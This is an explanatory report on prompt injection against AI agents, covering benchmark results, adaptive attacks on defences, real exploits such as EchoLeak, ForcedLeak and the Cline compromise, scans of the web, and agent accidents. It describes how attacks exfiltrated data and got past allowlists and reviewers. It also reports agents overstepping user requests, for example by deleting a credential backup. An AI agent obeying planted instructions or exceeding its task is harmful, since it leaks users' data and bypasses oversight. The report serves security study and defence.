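Each test case has a user task, such as paying a bill, and an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Software plants an instruction to carry out the injection task somewhere an outsider could write, such as an email the agent will read while doing the user's task. When the agent finishes, one short program checks what changed in the simulated bank to see whether the attacker's goal was met, and another checks whether the user's task was done. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection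 that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The banking setting has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks, 27 injection tasks and 629 cases.

The researchers report three figures:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
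- the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- the attack success rate

The first two are necessary because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. An agent can also look secure because it is too weak to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested this as a reason why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also run the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, which shows whether the agent can carry them out.

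Attack success rates can leave out harm from attacks that only partly succeed. One injection task told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate was 0%, even though either action alone could harm the user.

The original scores are now out of date. In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed the user and the model by their correct names, and in about 23% when one of the names was wrong. The rate also varied by setting, reaching 92% in Slack, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read.

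Newer models do far better against the same kind of attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with no added defence. It completed 86.5% of the user tasks, and planted instructions succeeded in about two of 935 attempts (0.2%).

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The 0.2% rate describes how GPT-5.2 handled those particular attacks, which were written in advance and used unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, and revises it if it fails. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. Just choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised their attacks' success rate by about 10 percentage points.

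*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference adaptation makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model.

All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how well each one worked, and revising the best. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, but this proved unreliable. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. A third had a language model vary the most promising texts over many rounds. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks for a prize fund of $20,000.

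Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, gives the rates from the paper's main chart for the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed or weak attack | Automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 62% | 100% |
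| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and compares | 0% | 89% |

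The researchers tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, so the rows don't form a ranking. But the pattern is the same in every row, and most of the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants succeeded in every scenario. That 100% means that at least one person in a large crowd succeeded in each scenario. It doesn't measure how likely any one contestant was to succeed.

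The automated attacks had a similar advantage, since they could try each scenario many times. The last column of the table therefore measures whether a determined attacker can eventually get through, and it greatly overstates the chance that the next malicious email will work.

The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see the filter's confidence score after each try. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant would normally get much less feedback, though they could rehearse on their own copy of the product. Secrecy was of limited help to MELON, since the search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

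Some of the tests used models that are now old, such as Llama 3.3, so the study is better evidence about the defences than about current models. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can't prove that a defence is robust, and can only fail to prove that it is broken. When the success rate is low, how hard the testers tried is therefore as important as the rate itself.

### Attacks that falsify facts

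Even a thorough search can miss a type of attack that the testers never thought of. Choi and colleagues planted false facts instead of the instructions that most injection tests use, an attack they call agent data injection. The agent kept working on the user's task throughout.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent's tool fetches each comment with its author's name. The agent has good reason to rely on the names because GitHub supplies them, but anyone can write a comment. An attacker formats a comment so that the agent reads part of it as a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent then runs the attacker's command as if it were the maintainer's fix.

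A language model can make this mistake because it infers the structure of the records from how the text looks. Ordinary software would not, because it follows strict rules about which punctuation separates records. Choi and colleagues found that the attack often worked even with the wrong punctuation.

Researchers demonstrated a forged-comment attack on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another demonstration, a planted product review caused three browser agents to click a purchase button while trying to open more reviews. Approval prompts gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click without identifying the button. The programming agents cited the forged comment to justify their commands, so their requests would have looked reasonable even to a user who read them carefully.

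These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on real products. To measure success rates, the researchers ran separate tests on six models, asking questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's false answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for records, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases when it came from a web page.

They then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo, and 49.1% succeeded against GPT-5.2, which had resisted almost every planted instruction before. With 108 attacks, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap between 49.1% and 0.2%. The successful attacks are not always equally harmful, because either a harmful action or a false statement in the agent's answer could count as a success.

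A filter trained to recognise planted instructions caught 35% of the ordinary attacks but none of the 108 new ones, which contained no instructions. The only defence that stopped them all was a strict version of a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. With that defence, the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The attack success rate alone would not have shown this drop.

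According to The Hacker News, nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind. Lead author Woohyuk Choi told the site that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and that the team had not heard of any fix. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, so success rates for current models could differ.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Two attacks can have the same success rate even if users would spot one immediately and never notice the other. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) divides successful attacks into overt ones, where the agent's final message reveals what it did for the attacker, and covert ones, where the message mentions only the user's task. The attack success rate counts both kinds.

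They first examined 2,087 successes from existing attacks. The agent's final message tended to describe whatever it had done last. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's task. In 71% of the overt cases, it stopped after the attacker's task and reported it.

The researchers then designed an attack that encourages the agent to return to the user's task. They tested it on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases. The office setting accounts for 560 of these, compared with 240 of the 629 in the original version, so overall rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

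| Model | Attack success rate | Covert successes | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |

An older attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 almost as often, in 32.1% of cases, but only 2.6% were covert. The two attacks are about equally dangerous by the usual measure, success rate, but the new one was nine times as likely to leave the user unaware.

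A defence can lower the success rate without making the remaining attacks easier to notice. A defence that checks whether each tool call serves the user's request cut the new attack's success rate against Qwen3 from 55.4% to 11.2%, but 96% of the remaining successes were covert.

All four models are old and easier to attack than current ones, so the split between covert and overt attacks is more useful than the totals. A language model sorted the attacks, but the researchers checked a sample against human judgments and found good agreement. They considered only the agent's final message. Many agents display each tool call as they work, and a user who reads those could notice an attack that the final message doesn't mention. But the experiments on approval prompts showed that few people read such details closely for long.

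Some attacks may also take effect only after a test has ended. An agent with long-term memory can save planted text in one session and act on it weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026. Several described attacks that persist across sessions, but none of the benchmarks tested for them. Chu alone classified the papers. The search largely left out company reports and conference talks, so unpublished tests may exist.

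### The Trajectory Labs test

The 720 failed attacks that Anthropic announced in August 2026 came from a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model in the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

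| Model and mode | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automatic review | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude models without automatic review | 0.09% on average | about 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

(The last column is calculated from the published rates. The second row assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models.)

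Nearly all the attacks on the Claude models failed even without Anthropic's automatic reviewer. Adding it reduced the number of successes from about two to none, which is too small a drop to show that the reviewer made a difference, although Anthropic presented the result as evidence for it. The reviewer in Codex made a clear difference because more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving more for the reviewer to catch.

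A separate exercise better shows how well Anthropic's reviewer works alone. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and looked for ones that the reviewer would let through. At first the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, it missed 7% in a retest that included some previously unseen attacks. The attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so it should miss a smaller share of ordinary problems.

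If the model obeys 0.09% of attacks and the reviewer misses 7%, about six attacks in 100,000 would get past both, assuming that attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the reviewer. But an adaptive attacker would look for an attack that fools both, as Nasr and colleagues did when they got past models and filters together.

Trajectory Labs' attacks were not adaptive in this sense. The company optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them unchanged on all the others. This could have favoured either Anthropic or OpenAI. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, but Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses that made them work on Opus 4.7. An attacker who spent the same effort optimising attacks against the newer models might succeed more often.

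The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so it didn't test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and newer models have since come out, so the 5.83% may not be Codex's current rate.

Later in August, an outside researcher reported getting past Claude Code's automatic review in most trials, according to Willison (2026). Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* describes the sample as small. The method did not depend on the model obeying planted instructions, so the result doesn't contradict the zero success rate in Trajectory Labs' test, which covered only prompt injection. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic replied that the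 reviewer is a best-effort safeguard and not a security guarantee.

### What zero successes can rule out

A run of failed attacks, like a run of correct answers, can only put an upper limit on the true rate. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and treat any higher rate as implausible:

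p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

This gives a limit of about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. The right figure lies between the two and depends on how much the results of repeated attempts vary.

Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those tested, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that people have yet to invent. About two successes in 935 attempts is strong evidence of a low rate for planted instructions, but nobody could have predicted from it the 49.1% rate for agent data injection, which uses falsified facts.

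The public challenge in which an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 withstood about 6,000 messages has the same weakness. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.05%. But they all targeted one assistant with one set of rules, and many senders probably had similar ideas. The organiser (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*) thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. He also expects that weaker models would have done worse.

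The table gives the chance that repeated attempts at a low rate produce at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can spread attempts across many people. At a success rate of 1%, sending one email to each of 10,000 people with similar assistants would succeed about 100 times, and no victim would see more than one suspicious message.

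Very different risks can also produce the same average. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol could have come from about four scenarios that worked every time, or from 42 scenarios that each worked once in ten tries. In the first case, an attacker who found one could reuse it with near certainty. In the second, every attack would be unreliable, but more than half of the scenarios would work occasionally. Developers would need the results for each scenario to know which problem they had.

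### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Willison (2025) disagrees with the common argument that a defence that stops 99% of prompt injection attacks is worthwhile because no security measure is perfect. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which parameterised queries stop completely when developers use them correctly. If a developer makes a mistake, someone can report it and the developer can restore full protection. If the best available measure stopped only 99% of SQL injection attacks, he argues, no online service that relied on a database would be safe.

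Anthropic compares its reviewer with the human approval it replaces. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in an interview that the risks from prompt injection and data theft were "far lower than the average human reviewer". In the company's experiment, 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports Wu's claim for commands of that kind. The experiment is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because nobody tested human reviewers on Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios.

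The two standards suit different decisions. A developer who has already decided to let an agent run commands, and is choosing between approval prompts and automatic review, should compare those two options. Willison accepts that automatic review is the better choice there. But a developer deciding whether to give passwords to an agent that reads strangers' text can also withhold them, and then an attack can't steal them even if it fools the model. Compared with withholding the passwords, a 1% failure rate is poor, even if a tired human reviewer would do worse.

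Human and automatic reviewers also fail in different ways. A trick that works on one developer may not work on the next, but every user of a product has the same automatic reviewer, so an attacker who finds a reliable way past it can use that method against all of them. But the vendor can also watch for new attacks across all its users and update the reviewer for everyone at once, which is impossible with people. Willison welcomed this advantage when OpenAI described its plans for responding to attacks on its Atlas browser, but pointed out that such updates come too late for the first victims.

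Willison's standard is hard to meet because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The strict data-tracking system in Choi and colleagues' experiment came closest, but it left the agent unable to do most of its work. Willison wrote in August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code, but wanted more independent confirmation. Meanwhile, he planned to look for practical ways to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

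Neither standard measures a user's actual risk, which also depends on how often attackers try. If 1% of attacks succeed, an agent that reads one malicious page a year has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked that year, while a company whose agents read 1,000 such pages should expect about ten successful attacks. Laboratory tests can measure the success rate, but the number of attempts can only be estimated with evidence from deployed agents.

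## Reported attacks on deployed agents

Security researchers have made several widely used agents leak private data by planting text where the agents would read it. In one case an attacker reached a product's users, probably by the same means. Reports of these cases show how the attacks work, and scans of the web give a rough idea of how often people attempt them.

### Stolen data in an image's address

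Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past three safeguards.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the attacker could avoid it by phrasing the instructions in an email as an ordinary business request to the recipient. The instructions took effect only when the recipient asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.

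The chat window loaded images automatically, and the request for this image would carry the details to the attacker's server. Microsoft's last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received. The attacker could therefore send the request through Teams.

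EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link, though they did have to use Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing this kind of link and embedded images from content that came from outside. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, which targeted a real product but has no known victims, the first "real-world" exploit of its kind.

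ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce, used a similar route. Agentforce runs agents that work with a company's customer records. The planted text came in through Web-to-Lead, a website form where potential customers leave their details and anyone can type anything. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent also followed the instructions planted in it, collected other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

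Salesforce also had a list of approved domains, but it had let one of them expire. Willison describes how Noma's researchers registered that domain and received the lead data in their server logs. Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September 2025, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. Both changes stop data from leaving this way, but they don't make the model less likely to follow instructions in a form.

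### A name spelled out in links

The chatbot Claude can remember details from a user's past conversations and open web pages with its web_fetch tool. To guard against data theft, Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't simply tell Claude to add private data to an address and visit it.

Ayush Paul found that Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched, an exception that Willison (2026) described in July. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with more links, and presented it as an identity check for AI assistants. Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing from the links the site supplied, so it never had to compose an address. To spell "Anna" it would open four pages in turn, and the site's owner could read the name from the server's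 log.

The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person opening the same address would see a normal page. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* points out that people use details like a home town to answer security questions. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping web_fetch from following links on pages it fetches.

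### Other leaks and the routes they share

Researchers have demonstrated similar leaks in many other products. Willison describes these three.

| Product | What an attacker could get | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0 (September 2025) | Names and revenue figures from a client list | The agent passed an address containing the data to its web search tool |
| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | Source code and cloud credentials | The agent's browser opened an address containing the data |
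| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | Links that let anyone download the user's files | Images loaded when the user opened a message from the agent |

In the Notion attack, the planted text was white type on a white background in a PDF. In the Antigravity attack, it was one-pixel type on a web page made to look like a technical guide.

In all these leaks, as in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and Paul's attack, software sent the data out in a request to a web address that the attacker had chosen. Even an agent that can only read web pages can therefore communicate externally, which is the third element of the lethal trifecta.

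Lists of approved domains gave limited protection because they control where an agent sends data, but not who can read it or pass it on from there. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a few domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own. PromptArmor, a security company, showed in January 2026 that planted text could get the agent to upload a user's files there with the attacker's account key, so that the attacker could collect them later.

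A restriction on one tool may also fail to cover another. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held the credentials, so the model, Gemini, printed the file with a shell command instead.

### From a bug report to a software release

In the most serious of these cases, the attacker gained control of software instead of just reading data. Cline is an open-source programming agent with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up Claude to read each new issue (a public bug report or request) on Cline's GitHub page and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the issue's title went directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

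The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan's *Clinejection* explains that an issue title could get Claude to install a package that ran the attacker's code. Claude did so in every attempt on Khan's own copy of the project.

Claude's permissions let it read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing releases. But its workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code in Claude's workflow could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and copy its publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's main releases. An assessment of what an agent can reach therefore has to include other systems that use the files it can alter.

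Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no substantive reply. He published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

Cline had in fact deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

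Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), states that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed users' data. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs also judged the impact low, according to The Hacker News (2026). But the impact was low only because the attacker chose to add something harmless. With the same token, they could have published a program that stole passwords from everyone who installed it.

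The attacker probably got the token through prompt injection. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that showed signs of a tampered cache, and called the issue-reading workflow the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states outright that the attacker found Khan's test in public before he had announced it, then used prompt injection. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have done this, but doesn't identify the issue that contained the planted text.

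Cline made several changes:

- It removed the AI workflows that read issues, and said that any replacement would have no shell access.
- It stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials.
- It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific version of the source code.
- It now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page, which had shown no active tokens while the exposed one still worked.

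### How researchers report flaws

A researcher usually starts by showing that the attack works, called a proof of concept, on accounts or copies that they control. They then report the flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and publish. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Salesforce took six weeks to fix ForcedLeak, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The flaw became public 17 days after the fix.

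The Cline case shows what can go wrong when a company doesn't respond to a vulnerability report. Publication forced Cline to fix the flaw within half an hour, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers while one of the credentials was still active. The suspicious runs had begun more than a week before publication, though, so delaying it further might not have protected anyone. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to set deadlines for handling reports.

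Many companies pay bounties for reports of flaws, but usually not for flaws they already know about. Anthropic didn't pay Paul for reporting the web_fetch attack, saying it had already found the problem internally. Researchers can't check such statements, and those who don't expect to be paid have less reason to report flaws privately.

Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. When a researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data by loading images, Google classified this as intended behaviour, according to the researcher's post on Twitter. Google's page for bug hunters listed some related attacks, including data theft through the browser agent, as "known issues". These did not qualify for a bounty, but Google said it was working to fix them.

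These disputes are hard to settle because the harm can come from a combination of parts that each work as intended, such as an agent that reads a page and a window that displays an image. A company that regards prompt injection as permanent may also see little point in treating each example as a separate bug. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that prompt injection isn't a problem "you “solve” and move on".

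Many of the published accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and their headlines can suggest more than the companies found. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint on one email summariser with no safeguards. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, so the test is good evidence about that set-up, but it provides little evidence about commercial products with filters.

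*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the assistant of a bank with over 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and show them a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, found the vulnerability in its own testing, not by investigating a fraud.

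### What scans of the web found

Demonstrations can't show how often attackers try. Two companies published searches for planted text on the web in the same week of April 2026.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match and had people check the results. Most matches in a simple search were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

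Much of the remaining text wasn't criminal either. Some authors wrote it as a joke, for example to change an assistant's tone, and others wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

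The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but a three-month change is a weak basis for a forecast. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't say whether it adjusted for the archive's size, which varies from month to month.

Forcepoint published ten examples of indirect prompt injection from live websites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani presents them as proof that attackers are using the technique. One gave an agent step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a command to delete files, apparently backups.

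Several of the others look like jokes or protests by the sites' owners. One told AI systems that the copyright holder had forbidden them to answer and asked for a poem about corn instead. Another asked them to credit the site's author and mention cows. A third asked for an API key but also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

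Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Sewani suspected organised tools because the same wording appeared on several sites.

A larger academic study suggests that inference is weak. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many of these served to protect a site's content or detect bots, so shared wording may only mean that site owners copy each other.

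In the Common Crawl part of the study, site operators wrote about 81% of the injections, often in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to get private information, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own instructions.

The study found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages it searched, or about eight in a million. At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across roughly one every four months, and it would probably be a prank or an attempt to deter scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would follow the injections when summarising pages that contained them. The highest rate was 8% of trials, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure,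 the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Targeted attacks aren't necessarily as rare. Agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can push a page up the search results or send an email directly to a victim. Common Crawl omits most social media and has no private inboxes, so neither scan of it could have found the email in EchoLeak or the form entry in ForcedLeak. Scans that look for familiar phrases also miss attacks that avoid those phrases, as EchoLeak did to get past Microsoft's classifier. Because these search methods are best at finding crude attacks, it isn't surprising that most of the attacks they found were crude.

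### Evidence of criminals and victims

Some planted text clearly comes from criminals. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve the page. Unit 42 says that attackers are now using web-based injection, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad-checking system.

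In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two more campaigns. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, explains that the criminals had manipulated search engines to make agents more likely to find their pages. One page posed as documentation for a programming library and told agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it first.

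Zscaler tested its own agent on the pages with 26 models. Four made the payment. Two rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real one. The tests show that the scam could work on some models, but not that anyone's agent had paid. Payments into the criminals' wallet wouldn't prove that either, because the same site tried to trick human programmers, who could have sent the money.

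In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were turning to the technique. The report suggests growing interest but doesn't show that the attacks succeed.

Confirmed losses are harder to find. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". Published accounts of EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the web_fetch leak describe what researchers could take, but don't identify anyone who lost data to a criminal. The Cline release is stronger evidence of real harm than any of the demonstrations, because an outsider stole working credentials and put unwanted software on other people's machines.

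Other incidents with real victims can resemble prompt injection but have a different cause. In June 2026, Willison reported that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The hackers asked the bot directly instead of planting text for it to find. Meta had let the bot change an account's email address without adequately checking who was asking, so even a model that could perfectly separate users from outsiders would not have prevented the attack.

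Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes a startup founder who woke up to $449 in charges for AI services after an overnight intrusion. The attackers used AI as a tool, and the article doesn't attribute the theft to planted text. Counting such cases as prompt injection would overstate the number of known victims.

### What secrecy and selective publication hide

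The small number of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that few people were affected, because a person whose agent leaks data may never notice. In EchoLeak, the planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, and the only visible sign would have been something like a broken image. The stolen data also left through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft was in the best position to look for earlier thefts, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly it did so.

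Companies also find and fix flaws without announcing them. Anthropic said it already knew about the flaw in web_fetch, but the public learned of it from Paul's report. A company that suffers a theft may have legal or commercial reasons not to disclose it, and thieves have no reason to publicise a method that still works.

Selective publication also makes attacks look more successful than they are, because researchers rarely write up the ones that fail. Security companies choose their most striking examples, as Forcepoint did with its ten. The published cases can't show what share of agents are vulnerable, or whether Microsoft's products are weaker than those of a company nobody has tested. A popular product attracts more researchers, so it may have a longer list of known flaws even if it is safer.

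Headlines can also combine different problems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) blames one flaw for four attacks that researchers published in July. In one of them, another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, because ordinary software didn't check whether the click was real. Anthropic could fix that with a conventional check, but no such check can determine which sentences in an email a model should obey.

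## Agent accidents with no attacker

An agent can delete a database or publish private data even when no attacker has planted text for it to read. In these accidents, the user asks for something harmless, and the damage comes from how the agent carries out the request.

### How a harmless request goes wrong

Sometimes an agent does more than the user wanted. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some credentials for the live system that customers use. Three of the four deleted the backup. Across a larger set of tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs, but in none when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. The researchers built traps into every task and switched off permission checks, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. The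 comparison does show how much the wording of a request can affect whether an agent oversteps.

An agent may also act on an unchecked assumption. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent checked neither the size of the data nor the prices, and chose a database that cost $375 a month. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, when the whole set-up should have cost about $30.

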